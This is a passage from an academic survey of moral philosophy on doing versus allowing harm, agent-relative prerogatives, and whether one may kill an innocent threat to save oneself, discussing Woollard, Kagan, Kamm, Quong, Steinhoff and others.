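Jeff McMahan had proposed judging such cases differently, by whether the agent had provided the barrier and whether it still required something further from him. In one of McMahan's examples, an accountant misunderstands a client's instructions and is about to give a tenth of the client's income to a poor village when the client rings to stop him. McMahan says the client merely lets the villagers die, because the aid has not yet begun to work. Woollard changes the case so that interest from the client's bank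 account has been feeding the village for more than a year and requires no further effort from him. She thinks that because the money is his, he still merely allows harm if he takes it back, although he may owe the villagers some notice.

Philosophers still disagree about whether removing a barrier counts as doing harm. Quinn and Bennett hold that it always does, while Samuel Rickless treats every removal of a barrier to an existing threat as allowing harm. Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland put such removals in a third category, enabling harm. Woollard also had to amend her account to cover guns. In most guns, pulling the trigger moves a catch that was holding back a spring, so a man who shoots someone with his own gun seems merely to remove a barrier that belongs to him. She replies that the catch also helps to create the pressure that fires the bullet, and that a person does harm when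 he removes a barrier of his own that is part of what threatens the victim.

Woollard then tries to fill the gap that Howard-Snyder found in Quinn's argument. For something to belong to a person, others must generally need his consent to affect it, and he must be free to use it for his own purposes. A duty not to do harm secures the first condition, and a permission to allow harm secures the second. If belonging made no distinction between doing and allowing harm, neither Victor nor Bob would have the freedom that comes with having a body of his own. Victor's authority over his body would mean that nobody could let it come to harm, so it would extend to Bob's body and car, which Bob would have to use to protect Victor.

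This also gives Woollard an answer to Scheffler's question about why anyone should accept constraints. She thinks one may destroy a rare tree to prevent the destruction of several others, because the only objection to destroying it is that its loss is bad. But a person has authority over his body. If others were allowed to harm him whenever that prevented more harm elsewhere, they would be treating his body as a common resource. Scheffler might still ask why respect for this authority should not permit violating it once to prevent two violations. Woollard would have to reply that authority over one's body is not something for other people to maximise.

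Her argument is conditional, as she accepts, because it assumes that people's bodies belong to them without fully explaining why. Few people would deny this assumption. External things such as cars and money are more difficult, since we have to know who is entitled to them before we can say whether taking them away does harm.

### Doubts about the distinction

James Rachels compared Smith, who drowns his young cousin in the bath, with Jones, who enters the bathroom planning to drown his own cousin, finds the boy unconscious under the water and leaves him there. Rachels thought that Jones behaves just as badly as Smith, and concluded that killing is not in itself worse than letting die.

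Quinn responds that the doctrine concerns how much it takes to justify an act, not how bad the act is when nothing justifies it. Police entering a home without permission is easier to justify than another citizen doing so, but an unjustified police break-in is, if anything, worse. Since neither Smith nor Jones has any justification, they could be equally wicked even if killing normally requires a stronger one. Kamm doubts that the two men are morally equivalent. She thinks that if killing the culprit would bring the boy back to life, it would be permissible to kill Smith but not Jones. Kagan criticizes the distinction but also rejects Rachels's inference, because a factor can matter in some cases without making a difference in every pair of cases.

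Kagan doubts whether anyone can draw the distinction satisfactorily. One proposal is that a person merely allows a harm if it would also have happened had he never existed. Kagan imagines a king who refuses to feed his spendthrift younger brother, who then starves. The king clearly lets him die, but if the king had never existed, his brother would have inherited the throne and survived. Another proposal is to consider what would have happened had the agent acted differently, but this erases the distinction, since a drowning person would also have survived if the onlooker had saved her. These examples defeat both proposals. But Quinn and Woollard look at how the agent's conduct explains the harm, and neither relies on comparing the world with one in which the agent never existed.

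Bennett thinks the distinction between doing and allowing harm can be drawn but has no moral importance. In one of his cases, a man makes a daisy chain while a vehicle rolls to its destruction, although he could have put a rock in its way. Bennett explains the outcome by a negative fact, that the man did not move the rock. On his analysis, a fact about someone's behaviour is negative if most of the ways the person could have moved would have made it true. Almost anything the man might have done would have left the rock where it was. But if he had pushed the vehicle, only a few of his possible movements would have had that result. Bennett finds it obvious that the number of ways a person could have moved makes no moral difference in itself. He thinks killing usually seems worse than letting die because it is usually easier to avoid.

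Quinn replied with two cases. In the first, if Henry keeps perfectly still, dust will settle on a circuit and set off an explosion that kills Bill, and any movement will prevent it. On Bennett's analysis, Henry's stillness is positively relevant to Bill's death, because few of his options lead to it. In the second, any movement by Henry sets off the explosion, so if he waves his arm, Bennett would class his relevance as negative. Yet it seems permissible for Henry to stay still in the first case if he has to do so to save five others, but not to move in the second for the same purpose. The distinction people find important does not seem to be the one Bennett dismisses. Bennett could answer that keeping still sometimes does harm, as when a man sitting on someone's chest suffocates her by refusing to move.

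Woollard argues that even Bennett's version has some moral importance. If Bob had to park his car in front of the boulder, he could use the car for almost nothing else at that moment, whereas if he only has to refrain from pushing the boulder, he can do nearly anything else he likes. Requiring a person to make something specific happen therefore takes away much more of his control over what belongs to him than requiring him to refrain from something.

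McMahan (1993), in *Killing, Letting Die, and Withdrawing Aid*, doubts that the distinction could carry so much weight, even if everyone agreed on how to draw it. When someone can kill one person to save two, he finds it hard to believe that how she acts on that single occasion could matter more than all the extra life that would be lost if she refrained. Quinn and Woollard can reply that their claim is about what the one person can refuse, not about how the manner of an act compares with the value of a life. The lives of the other two also have great value, but that does not give them authority over the one person's life. Still, the two who die might reasonably ask why that person's authority should matter more than their survival.

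Kamm gives a simpler reason to think that the distinction matters at least somewhat. Suppose that a trolley is heading towards five people and a bystander could turn it onto a track where it would kill five others. If killing people were morally no different from letting them die, she would be permitted either to turn the trolley or to leave it alone. But it seems clear that she must leave it alone.

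### Costs to the agent

These arguments support a stronger duty not to harm, but not an absolute one. Woollard says that strong enough considerations can override a person's authority over his body and belongings. A man may have to risk damaging his car to take someone with a heart attack to hospital, but the car is still his. But she thinks he would have authority in name only if it disappeared whenever something important was at stake, so she denies that Bob may kill Victor to save himself.

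Bob's danger may still matter. Barry and Øverland hold that people must bear greater costs to avoid doing harm than to avoid enabling it, and greater costs to avoid enabling harm than to avoid merely allowing it. On such a view, the agent's own costs can matter in all three cases, but they must be larger to justify doing the harm herself.

A prerogative to harm could therefore be small. Suppose a passer-by may injure Victor only to prevent a harm to someone else that is at least twenty times as great, while Bob may inflict the same injury to prevent a harm to himself that is at least ten times as great. Bob still could not kill Victor to save his own life, because the two losses would be equal. He would also need a far stronger reason to injure Victor than to refuse to help him, as the doctrine requires. Yet he could injure Victor to protect himself in some cases where the passer-by could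 not do so to protect someone else. Quinn, Kamm and Woollard explain why Victor has a strong claim against being harmed, but their explanations leave open whether Bob may give a threat to himself more weight against that claim than an equal threat to someone else.

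## Whether the cost to oneself can outweigh a duty not to harm

Stopping the boulder that is rolling towards Victor would cost Bob his life, and most people think this is why he may drive on. But refraining from pushing the other boulder onto Victor would also cost Bob his life. Anyone who lets the cost count against the duty to help has to explain why it counts for less, or for nothing, against the duty not to harm. Kagan raised this as a challenge to the consistency of views that combine prerogatives with constraints. His rich uncle case showed a different problem, which arises when a view has a prerogative but no constraints.

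A duty not to harm can be demanding even though a person can obey it by doing nothing. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, if someone can survive only by killing an innocent person, a duty not to kill him requires her to accept her own death. David Sobel suggests a reason for treating duties to aid and duties not to harm differently. He argues that people who find consequentialism too demanding already rely on the distinction between doing and allowing, since they object to the death the agent would bring on herself but not to the deaths of those she leaves unaided. If that were their whole objection, it would not apply to a duty not to kill, which requires her only to let herself die. The encyclopedia replies that such a duty is still demanding, because demandingness depends on how a duty affects the person who has to obey it.

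### Three answers

Philosophers have responded to the challenge in three main ways: uniform weighing, exclusion and selective weighing.

On uniform weighing, the agent's costs count against all her duties, but constraints are harder to outweigh. She might be permitted to let someone die to avoid losing her legs, but not to kill him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with invented numbers. Suppose that intentionally killing an innocent person is permissible only if it saves at least 100 others, and that the agent's permission to save her own life is as strong as her duty to save ten strangers. Her own survival then falls far short of justifying the killing by itself, but it can make up for a small shortfall in the number saved. If the killing would save 90 people, including her, she may kill.

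The figure of 90 is correct only if her life counts both as one of the 90 that matter impartially and, through her permission, as ten more, for a total of 100. Her survival then counts for as much as the survival of eleven strangers. Scheffler's formula, with M at 10, would instead count her life as ten in total. Saving 90 people would then count as saving 99, so the killing would have to save 91 people, including her. The difference of one life matters little here, but a consistent agent has to count the same way when she refuses to help. If her life counts for eleven, she may let eleven strangers die to save herself, rather than ten.

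It also matters whether her stake can help make an act obligatory or only permissible. Suppose the killing would save 95 people, including her. If her stake counted toward an obligation, and she had to act on whichever side was weightier, she would do wrong by sparing the victim and dying with the others. It seems much more plausible that her stake gives her only a permission, so that she may kill him but does not have to.

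Uniform weighing is consistent, but it weakens the victim's protection against the person who has most to gain from his death, while a passer-by who could save the same 90 people by killing him would have to leave him alone. It also becomes alarming if some costs have unlimited weight. Some versions of the prerogative imply that nobody ever has to accept being tortured to death, however many lives it would save. If that cost had the same unlimited weight against constraints, a person would be permitted to kill any number of innocent people to escape it. To avoid this, a defender of uniform weighing has to limit the weight of the agent's costs even when she is only refusing to help.

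According to exclusion, which Thomson, Victor Tadros and Frowe accept, a cost has no extra weight against a constraint when it falls on the agent. Saving enough people can still justify a killing, but the agent counts as only one of them. The killing in the example would therefore have to save 100 people, whether or not she was among them.

Whether this is consistent depends on the rest of the view. W. D. Ross, a British philosopher of the early twentieth century, held that we have duties not to kill, lie or break promises, and must otherwise do as much good as we can. He gives the agent's interests no extra weight against the duty to do good, so he can consistently give them none against the duty not to kill. Frowe also avoids the challenge, because she rejects prerogatives altogether. The challenge applies to those who explain the permission to refuse aid by the size of the agent's loss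 but ignore the same loss when she considers harming someone.

Quong and Kamm accept selective weighing, on which the cost to the agent counts against some constraints but not others. On this view, a person may turn a trolley away from herself even though it will kill a bystander, while a third party may not turn it for her. She may also throw a bomb that destroys the trolley and kills a bystander. But she may not throw someone in front of the trolley, because that would be killing him as a means. Many who accept selective weighing also think that a person may kill an innocent threat, even though she intends that death. They therefore have to explain why the cost to her counts against only some constraints, and why it permits killing in these particular cases.

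Uniform weighing could produce many of the same verdicts as selective weighing without a special rule. Suppose that killing someone as a side effect is permissible if it saves five others, but killing someone as a means must save 100. A stake equivalent to ten lives would then be enough to permit an agent to turn the trolley, but not to throw a person in front of it. The two views would still disagree about killing someone as a means to save 90 others, since uniform weighing would add her stake to reach 100 and selective weighing would not count it. Few people have clear intuitions about whether such a killing must save 90 people or 100, so cases alone are unlikely to settle the matter. It would be better to ask why the agent's costs count against the duty to help.

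### The personal point of view

Scheffler bases prerogatives on people's disproportionate concern for their own lives and projects. As the rich uncle case showed, that concern gives no reason to count an agent's costs only when she refuses to help. Once someone adds constraints on other grounds, it is natural to weigh those costs in the same way against the duty to help and the duty not to harm. Bob's attachment to his life would count against both duties, though it would be less likely to outweigh the duty not to kill.

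In *Moral Status and Agent-Centred Options*, Lazar finds the same problem in two common arguments for prerogatives. One is that people could not live fulfilling lives if they always had to pursue the overall good, and the other is that human beings are not capable of such impartiality. But some people can pursue their projects only by harming others, and many would find it hard to respect others' rights if their own lives were at stake. Both arguments therefore seem to permit harm unless a separate principle forbids it. Lazar thinks an argument for prerogatives is stronger if it explains its own limits. That preference is reasonable, but it does not refute the two arguments, since a moral view can rest on more than one principle.

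The personal point of view also seems to justify too few refusals. Many people think volunteering one evening a fortnight is optional, even though it would hardly ruin anyone's life and most people could bring themselves to do it. The personal point of view also doesn't easily explain why a person may favour someone else over herself. In one of Lazar's examples, a dehydrated traveller may give the last of the water to a companion who needs it less, even though she presumably cares more about her own thirst. If some prerogatives rest on something other than self-concern, that other basis might provide the limits that the personal point of view lacks.

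### Authority over what is one's own

In Woollard's account, people may refuse to help because their bodies and belongings are theirs to use. A duty to use them for someone else would be what she calls a normative imposition, in which that person's needs intrude on what belongs to the owner. Bob may therefore keep his car for the drive to hospital. The same reasoning does not permit him to push the boulder, because that intrudes on Victor's body, over which Bob has no claim.

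Lazar has defended a related proposal, on which people own their interests and so have a say in whether those interests count for or against an act. Bob could then decide how far to insist on his own interests, but Victor would have the same control over his. If prerogatives rest on ownership of either kind, they seem to permit only refusing to help.

On this approach, whether someone may refuse does not depend only on how much she would lose. In *On Doing and Allowing Harm*, an interview with 3:16 AM, Woollard says she is inclined to think that nobody has to break their own legs to save a child, partly because it would be so hard to do. But she also thinks it matters whether someone must injure herself to save the child or would be injured as a side effect of the rescue, and she connects this with the protection people need against normative imposition. Two people facing the same injury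 could therefore have different duties.

Still, the loss must matter to some extent. The drowning woman and the passing sailor both have authority over their own arms, but only she may leave the two strangers to drown, and the obvious difference is that only she would die by helping them. So a person's authority must be stronger when she has more to lose, which again raises the question of why a large loss should not also count against someone else's authority. Woollard could answer that the prospect of death strengthens Bob's claim to use his own car, but that no claim to the car, however strong, is a claim on Victor's body.

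A further difficulty is that, on her own view, pressing needs can override people's authority over what belongs to them. So Bob may presumably take Victor's car to get to hospital if Victor does not need it. The agent's own need can therefore sometimes justify intruding on what belongs to others, but it does so in the same way anyone's need would. A passer-by could take the car on Bob's behalf, so Bob does not need a prerogative to justify taking it.

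Woollard argues that if Bob were permitted to kill Victor, Victor's authority over his own body would exist in name only. This does not settle the marginal cases, because Victor's body would still seem to be his if others could kill him only to save 100 people, or 90 if the killer was one of them. Blair (2015), in *Fiona Woollard, Doing and Allowing Harm*, explains her doctrine partly in terms of the personal cost that would permit someone to allow a given harm. On this reading, doing the harm requires a stronger justification, which might in principle be a greater personal cost. Authority explains why people may refuse to help without assuming that personal cost has a weight that could also count in favour of harming. But it does not prove that personal cost has no such weight.

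### Status as an end

Kamm connects prerogatives with the idea that persons are ends in themselves. If people always had to do whatever promoted the most good, they would matter only as means to it. Lazar develops a similar argument. He accepts that people's well-being matters, but holds that people also matter unconditionally, however much or little well-being is at stake for them. If someone had to accept a loss of 10 units of well-being whenever this would give another person 11, she would matter only for what she added to the total. Since she matters in more than that way, she must be permitted to refuse at least some sacrifices.

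The same is true of everyone else. If she imposed a loss of 10 on a stranger to gain 11 for herself, she would be treating the stranger as a cell in the spreadsheet. Lazar therefore thinks that what entitles a person to favour herself also forbids her to harm others in pursuing her own interests. He tries in this way to supply the limit he finds missing from other arguments for prerogatives.

As it stands, Lazar's argument rules out only close trade-offs. It does not show that an agent may never impose a loss of 10 on someone else to avoid a loss of 1,000 to herself. Lazar allows that a harm can be permissible if the benefits outweigh both the harm and the extra protection that the victim's status provides. It is unclear whether the agent's own status gives her losses extra weight in that comparison.

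There is some reason to think that Lazar's argument for prerogatives does not extend to the duty not to harm. Suppose that a woman can save her life only by crippling a stranger, and that this duty requires her to die instead. The total good would be higher if she crippled him, so the duty does not treat her as important only for what she adds to that total. She may have other complaints, but not the one that Lazar uses to establish prerogatives. His argument therefore fits better with exclusion than with uniform weighing.

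Kamm, however, accepts selective weighing, and the idea that people are ends could support part of her position. If people are not available for others to use, that is a reason to treat killing as a means differently from killing as a side effect. But it does not explain why danger to the person turning the trolley should count for more than danger to anyone else.

Kagan objected more broadly to Kamm's account that people have one kind of high status if they matter so much that nobody may use them, but would have another if their needs could require others to make sacrifices for them. It is not obvious which is better. Lazar replies that we need not choose, because people can have claims to help without having to accept every sacrifice that would produce slightly more good.

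One could also accept that status forbids people to sacrifice others but deny that it permits them to refuse to sacrifice themselves. Lazar thinks this would be inconsistent, because if a person had a duty to bear a loss for others, those others could usually make her bear it, for example through taxation, which would treat her as a mere contributor to the total. This reply is convincing for money but less so for bodies. Many people would say that the state may not take a kidney by force, even from someone who ought to donate it. If they are right, a ban on taking the kidney does not by itself show that the person may keep it.

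### Waivable rights against oneself

In *From Rights to Prerogatives*, Muñoz starts from the idea that constraints and prerogatives must be connected. Others may not throw a person onto the tracks to save five workers, and she does not have to throw herself. He objects that basing prerogatives on self-interest makes this connection a coincidence. In his dissertation, *What We Owe to Ourselves* (2019), he also argues that if a person's own interests had more weight for her, it would be hard to see why giving up a kidney is admirable rather than wrong. That is a problem only if her interests can oblige her to favour herself, since a permission to do so would leave her free to donate.

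He first considers whether prerogatives could come from ordinary rights. Even if no stranger has a right to a person's kidney, it does not follow that she may keep it when donating would do more good. Someone who dumps sludge on the moon violates no one's rights but still acts wrongly, because he spoils something valuable. Nor is it enough that others have no right to interfere. People who have promised not to stop a sect from feeding its children a harmful herb may have to let it happen, but the parents still act wrongly.

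Muñoz proposes instead that each person has the same rights against herself as against others, and can waive them in the same way. He takes the idea from an argument that Kagan discussed and rejected. Suppose that Amanda can save Bert's life only by crushing an arm. If the arm belongs to Clayton, she may not crush it without his consent. If it is her own, the same rule seems to forbid her to crush it without her own consent, so she does not have to make the sacrifice. But this would make the sacrifice wrong whenever she was unwilling, whereas most people think it is optional.

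To solve this, Muñoz separates deliberating about an act from defending it. If Amanda decides to crush her arm, she consents, and her right lapses before she can violate it. So the right gives her no reason against the sacrifice while she is deliberating. But if she decides to keep her arm, she has not waived the right and can cite it when others demand that she do more. "It's mine" is then as good a defence as "it's his" would be if they had asked her to crush Clayton's arm. A great enough benefit can override either right.

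This defence does not cover harming others. Amanda cannot cite her right over her own arm to justify crushing Clayton's arm to save herself, and he can object that the arm is his. The woman in Seize is in the same position. Since the strangers have no right that she kill people to save them, the symmetry between self and others implies that she has no right against herself to be saved that way. Her case for killing would then be no better than a third party's if he killed at her request. So the account explains the permission to refuse aid in a way that supports exclusion.

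Many philosophers doubt that there are any rights against oneself. Marcus Singer argued that whoever holds a right can release others from the corresponding duty, but that nobody can release herself from a duty. Muñoz replies that people often release themselves from duties. For example, a student has to sit an exam until he signs a form and drops the class. Some may suspect that the student only changes the conditions under which his duty to the university applies.

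Muñoz finds another objection more serious. If donating a kidney would do more good, perhaps the donor should waive her right to keep it, just as someone who has promised to give blood should not invoke his right to refuse. To answer this, Muñoz has to suppose that she also has a right against herself not to lose the first right, a further right not to lose that one, and so on. As partial evidence, he suggests that if the state seized a person's bicycle but let him ride it whenever he liked, it would owe him compensation just for the loss of his rights over it. But even if he has such a claim against the state, he may not have one against himself, and Muñoz admits it is far from obvious that these further rights exist.

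If every prerogative came from rights of this kind, nobody could have a special permission to harm innocent people to save herself. Quong's account of self-defence against innocent threats in the Carnegie Council interview depends partly on such a permission. He could accept that rights explain why people may keep their kidneys, but he would have to base this further permission on the defender's own stake.

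## Killing an innocent person to save one's own life

Someone throws Tom, who is unconscious, off a cliff. Ruth is stuck directly beneath him. If he lands on her, he will survive but she will die. She can save herself only by destroying him in mid-air with her ray gun.

The case is a variant of Nozick's example of the person blown down a well, and many people's first reaction is that Ruth may fire. *Justifying Defense against Non-Responsible Threats and Justified Aggressors* (Steinhoff 2014) reports that most philosophers accept this, as does the law in most Western countries. Explaining why she may fire is much harder. Tom has done nothing, so it is unclear how he could have lost his right not to be killed. One innocent person will die whether or not Ruth fires, so killing him is not the lesser evil. A defence of Ruth must show either that Tom lacks the right or that the danger to her can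 justify infringing it (acting against a right that he still has).

### Whether Tom will violate a right

Thomson argued in 1991 that Tom lacks the right not to be killed by Ruth, because he will violate her right if he lands on her. She reasons that since Tom has no right to kill Ruth, he has a duty not to kill her, and he will breach that duty if he lands on her.

On Thomson's view, Ruth may shoot Tom for the same reason she may shoot a murderer. Tom's innocence makes no difference, because Thomson thinks a person can violate a right without doing anything.

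Quong compares Tom to a boulder to challenge the inference from lacking a right to having a duty. A boulder has no right to kill Ruth either, but nobody thinks it has a duty not to. Kamm has suggested avoiding this objection by applying the argument only to moral agents. Anyone who thinks Tom has a right not to be killed already believes that he differs from a boulder. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that people can fail in a duty without exercising any agency, as when someone forgets a lunch he promised to attend. But he could have written the date down, whereas there was nothing Tom could have done.

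Burri (2015), in *A Rights-Based Perspective on Permissible Harm*, finds Thomson's view more plausible when considered from Ruth's side. Ruth's rights set a boundary around her body, which Tom will cross whether or not he can help it. If she may not stop him, she has to bear his bad luck in being thrown. Burri still rejects the view, because it implies that Tom has a duty he cannot fulfil. Thomson also has trouble explaining why Ruth may not kill someone who innocently blocks her escape, a killing Thomson herself thought wrong.

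Kamm and Tadros try to show that Tom is in a weaker position than a bystander without claiming that he will violate Ruth's right not to be killed. Kamm appeals instead to a right not to have other people's bodies on one's own. If Tom could steer away from Ruth but would break a leg doing so, Kamm thinks he would have to steer, although a bystander would not have to break a leg to save her. Since Tom cannot steer, others may impose that injury on him. Tadros thinks people have a special responsibility for what their bodies do, and that Tom would have to give up a foot. He adds that Ruth may even kill Tom, because she would only be getting rid of him, not using him.

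Burri agrees about the foot but not about the killing. Owning a piano would not make her morally responsible if it crushed someone through no fault of hers, and she doesn't see why a body she cannot control should be different. Even so, if Ruth could save her life by breaking Tom's leg, she would not need a prerogative, because he would have to accept that harm if he were awake. She needs a further justification only because she has to kill him.

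### Whether Tom is like a bystander

Michael Otsuka argued in 1994 that killing an innocent person to save one's own life is not justified. Burri sets out his argument as a series of cases. In the first, a piano is falling towards Ruth, and Paul is standing at a window of the building it fell from. Ruth can vaporise the piano with a ray, but the ray will also kill Paul. Otsuka thinks she may not fire. In the second case, Paul is sitting on top of the piano, through no choice of his own. He is still innocent, and Otsuka denies that a change of position could make him lose his rights. In the third, there is no piano, and Paul's own weight will crush Ruth. Otsuka thinks this makes no moral difference either. He concludes that if Ruth may not kill Paul at the window, she may not kill him when he is falling on her.

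McMahan reaches the same conclusion from a view about fairness. He thinks that when someone has to suffer a harm, it should fall on whoever is morally responsible for making it unavoidable. A murderer is responsible for forcing a choice between his own life and his victim's, but Tom isn't responsible for anything. Otsuka and McMahan both assume that it is wrong to kill a person who is not liable in order to save only one other.

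Otsuka's cases show at most that Paul and Tom have the same protection. Someone confident that Ruth may shoot Tom could infer instead that she may vaporise the piano. Philosophers who accept selective weighing already believe something similar, since they permit a person to destroy a trolley with a bomb that will also kill a bystander. The cases are more awkward for Thomson, who thinks that Ruth may kill Tom but not a bystander. She has to say that Paul loses his right when the piano disappears, because only then will he himself kill Ruth. This view is possible, but it makes a great deal depend on whether Ruth is about to die under Paul or under the piano he is sitting on.

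### A permission to infringe Tom's right

Nancy Davis, in *Abortion and Self-Defense* (1984), and Quong, in *Killing in Self-Defense* (2009), accept that Tom keeps his right but deny that Ruth has to let him crush her. In Public Ethics Radio's *Jon Quong on Self-Defense* (2012), Quong explained that the moral permission to favour one's own life includes a permission to infringe the falling person's right when one would otherwise die.

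Quong applies the same reasoning to a careful driver whose car skids on ice towards a pedestrian. McMahan holds that the driver is liable because she chose to drive knowing there was a small chance of killing someone. Quong replies that a careful driver treats pedestrians with the respect they are due, so she forfeits no rights if her car skids anyway. The pedestrian may still blow up the car, but only because the pedestrian's own life is at stake.

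Quong kept this prerogative in his book *The Morality of Defensive Force* (2020). According to Christie's *Mortal Mistakes* (2022), the book combines it with an account of liability that depends on how a person treats others. Suppose a householder attacks an innocent caller because all the evidence suggests that the caller is a murderer. On Quong's account, the householder is liable, even though his mistake is reasonable, because he treats the caller as having lost a right that the caller still has. But if the evidence suggests that the caller is attacking because someone has drugged him against his will, the householder is not liable, because a person who relies on a prerogative does not assume that the other has lost any rights.

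The weak point in Quong's account is the claim that one person's survival can justify infringing another's right to life. Quong conceded in 2009 that saving a single life, even one's own, does not seem important enough to justify this. He tried to weaken this impression with a case in which a trolley is about to kill a child, whose parent can turn it onto a side track, where it will kill a trapped man. Quong thinks the parent may turn the trolley, although one innocent person dies either way.

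Steinhoff agrees about the parent but thinks the case does not help Ruth. The parent has a duty to protect the child, even if he secretly wants the child dead. Ruth has no such duty to protect herself. The parent also redirects an existing danger, while Ruth creates a new one. Steinhoff then describes a fan who values a rock star's life above his own. A tiger is chasing the star and a stranger, and a nearby boat can save only one of them. The stranger is faster, so the fan shoots him. The fan cares about the star as much as anyone cares about himself, but he has still committed murder.

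Quong could answer that only concern for oneself, or for people to whom one is specially related, carries this extra weight, which would exclude the fan's concern for the star. But then Ruth's permission would not come simply from how much her life matters to her, since the star's life matters just as much to the fan. Quong would still need to explain why it matters morally that the life is Ruth's own.

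### The violinist

In *Agent-Relative Prerogatives to Do Harm*, Quong tried to support the permission with a case Thomson made famous in her defence of abortion. A violinist has a fatal kidney disease. While he is unconscious, a group of music lovers connects his circulatory system to a woman's against her will. He will recover if she stays connected for nine months, but he will die if she unplugs herself now.

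Quong's argument can be put in five steps:

1. The woman may unplug herself.
2. The violinist is not liable, because he has done nothing to forfeit his rights.
3. Unplugging him does not have better results, since it costs him his life and saves her nine months of serious inconvenience.
4. Unplugging him is relevantly similar to intentionally killing a nonliable person in self-defence.
5. Some killings of nonliable people in self-defence are therefore permissible, and neither liability nor better results can explain why.

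Quong begins only with the first step, which almost everyone accepts, and concludes that the explanation is an agent-relative prerogative.

The best-known difficulty, raised in Steinhoff (2016), *Quong on Agent-Relative Prerogatives to Do Harm*, is that someone can lack a right without having forfeited it, because he may never have had it. Steinhoff thinks the violinist never had a right to stay connected. If so, the woman infringes no right by unplugging herself, and the case does not show a person's own interests outweighing someone else's right. Quong holds that people who infringe rights owe compensation. As evidence that the woman does not infringe one, Steinhoff observes that no Western legal system would let the violinist's dependants sue her for wrongful death.

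The legal evidence isn't decisive, because courts could have practical reasons for rejecting such a claim. But Quong's argument depends on the violinist having the right, and Steinhoff finds no defence of that assumption in the article. Steinhoff also thinks people can lose rights through no fault of their own. A driver who goes blind loses his right to drive, and someone who catches a dangerous infection may lose his right to move about freely. So even if the violinist once had a right not to be unplugged, the fact that he did nothing wrong would not prove that he still has it.

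Another problem with the fourth step is that it is unclear how closely Tom resembles the violinist. That depends partly on why he would survive the fall. Suppose he would survive only because Ruth's body cushioned his landing. He would be what Burri calls a profiting threat, a category she says other writers seldom distinguish. If Ruth shot him, he would, like the violinist, lose only life that he could have had through another person's body, and she could spare him only by letting him intrude on hers. Kamm regards these two properties as essential to letting die. If Kamm is right that a killing with both properties is no harder to justify than letting die, Ruth can shoot Tom without any special permission to harm.

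Suppose instead that Tom would land in deep sand and survive whether or not Ruth was there. If Ruth killed him, she would take a life that he did not owe to her, so killing him would be harder to justify than unplugging the violinist. She most needs a prerogative to harm in this version, but the violinist case supports it least here.

### What a stranger may do

One test of whether Ruth's permission is agent-relative is what a stranger may do. Imagine one on a nearby ledge who also has a ray gun and does not know either of them. If Tom is liable, the stranger may shoot him. Thomson held that the permission to defend others goes hand in hand with the permission to defend oneself. On Quong's view, the stranger has to stay out of it. Tom and Ruth are equally innocent, and only Ruth has her own life at stake. (Whether her family or friends could shoot Tom is a further question about acting for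 someone else.)

Tom's liability also affects whether he may fight back and whether Ruth would owe compensation. The table shows what three of the views imply if Ruth tries to shoot Tom and he wakes up in time to defend himself.

| View | May Ruth kill Tom? | May a stranger intervene? | May Tom fight back? | Would Ruth owe compensation for killing him? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomson | Yes | Yes, for Ruth | No | No |
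| Otsuka | No | Yes, for Tom | Yes | Yes |
| Quong | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

On Otsuka's view, Tom and the stranger may stop Ruth because she would be an unjust attacker responsible for her actions.

People's intuitions are less clear about the stranger than about Ruth. Kamm thinks that others may side with the victim when one of the two faces a very serious harm, because Tom is about to be somewhere he has no right to be. If she is right, others share Ruth's permission, and her own stake probably doesn't explain it. Someone who thinks that the stranger must do nothing has only a weak reason to prefer Quong's explanation, since Otsuka also forbids the stranger to shoot Tom.

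Burri thinks that both sides have looked for an imbalance between two people in much the same position. Each is innocent, and each will survive only if the other dies. She concludes that Ruth should flip a coin, which gives them an equal chance of surviving. A stranger who had to decide between them would naturally do this, and Burri thinks that Ruth has to be just as impartial. She rejects the idea that Ruth has a prerogative to save her own life. But if Ruth wins the toss, she still kills Tom. The fairness of the toss would have to justify the killing, since Burri denies that Ruth could justify it by preferring herself.

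### Whether both may fight

If Ruth's permission comes from the value her life has for her, Tom has the same permission, because his life matters as much to him. If he wakes up with his own ray gun, he may shoot back. The encyclopedia cites Jeremy Waldron, who describes the seeming paradox that two people could each be justified in trying to kill the other.

The paradox disappears once we distinguish two things people call rights. A claim-right gives other people a duty, such as a duty not to interfere. A person with a liberty to do something merely has no duty not to do it. If Ruth had a claim-right to shoot Tom, he would have a duty to let her, and he could not have the same claim-right against her. But they can both have a liberty to shoot, just as two runners are each free to try to win a race. Morality then does not determine which of them should survive, and in practice it will be whoever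 is quicker or better armed.

A symmetrical permission to fight does not prove that there is a prerogative. Steinhoff accepts the symmetry but explains it by saying that Tom and Ruth both lose their claim-rights. Each poses a threat without having a right to, and they cannot both have claim-rights when only one of them can live. Each is left with a liberty to fight. Steinhoff agrees with Quong about what the two may do, but denies that either would infringe the other's rights.

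The two views differ on compensation. Steinhoff says that if Ruth injured Tom while they were trying to vaporise each other, Tom could hardly demand compensation for something he had tried to do to her. This seems right when both are armed and awake, but it is less convincing in the original case, where Tom is unconscious and has not tried to do anything. Many people would feel that Ruth owed his family something, although that feeling might reflect decency or gratitude for her survival rather than a debt.

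In *Self-Defense as Claim Right, Liberty, and Act-Specific Agent-Relative Prerogative*, Steinhoff argues that an attacker's loss of rights cannot by itself justify harming him. It shows only that the victim would not wrong him by doing so. Even if a cat has no right to life, for example, it does not follow that anyone may kill it. Steinhoff finds the further justification in a prerogative to give special weight to one's interest in defending oneself. He thus accepts that a person's own stake can help to justify a killing, but denies that it can override a right that the other person still has.

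Frowe has moved away from symmetry. In 2008 she gave an argument roughly similar to Quong's. Steinhoff reports that she later accepted symmetrical defence in the case of a bomber who, in a just war, attacks an ammunition factory and will foreseeably kill innocent people nearby. The bomber acts permissibly because the bombing is the lesser evil. Frowe thought that he owed his victims compensation but was not liable to attack, and that they could defend themselves anyway. Steinhoff objected that she had not explained how they could be permitted to do so if the bomber still had his right not to be killed.

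By 2018, Frowe had reached a much stricter view of similar cases. Suppose an engineer is about to turn the trolley towards a workman on the side track, who can save himself by killing her. Frowe argues that the engineer normally has a duty to save the five, and that morality cannot require her to turn the trolley while permitting the workman to stop her. He may not even jam the switch without harming her. Once the five are safe, he still may not kill her to save himself, because she is not liable and her death would not be the lesser evil. The same reasoning would forbid Ruth to shoot Tom unless he is liable. Frowe's later rejection of prerogatives fits this view, because a prerogative is the only other basis on which Quong would allow Ruth to fire.

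McMahan has also changed his mind about the bomber. He once found it hard to believe that civilians were not permitted to defend themselves against him, but came to think that they may not kill him. In the trolley case, McMahan takes the intermediate view that the workman may jam the switch but may not kill the engineer. Quong thinks the workman may kill the engineer, at least when this does not stop her from saving the five.

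### Limits on the permission

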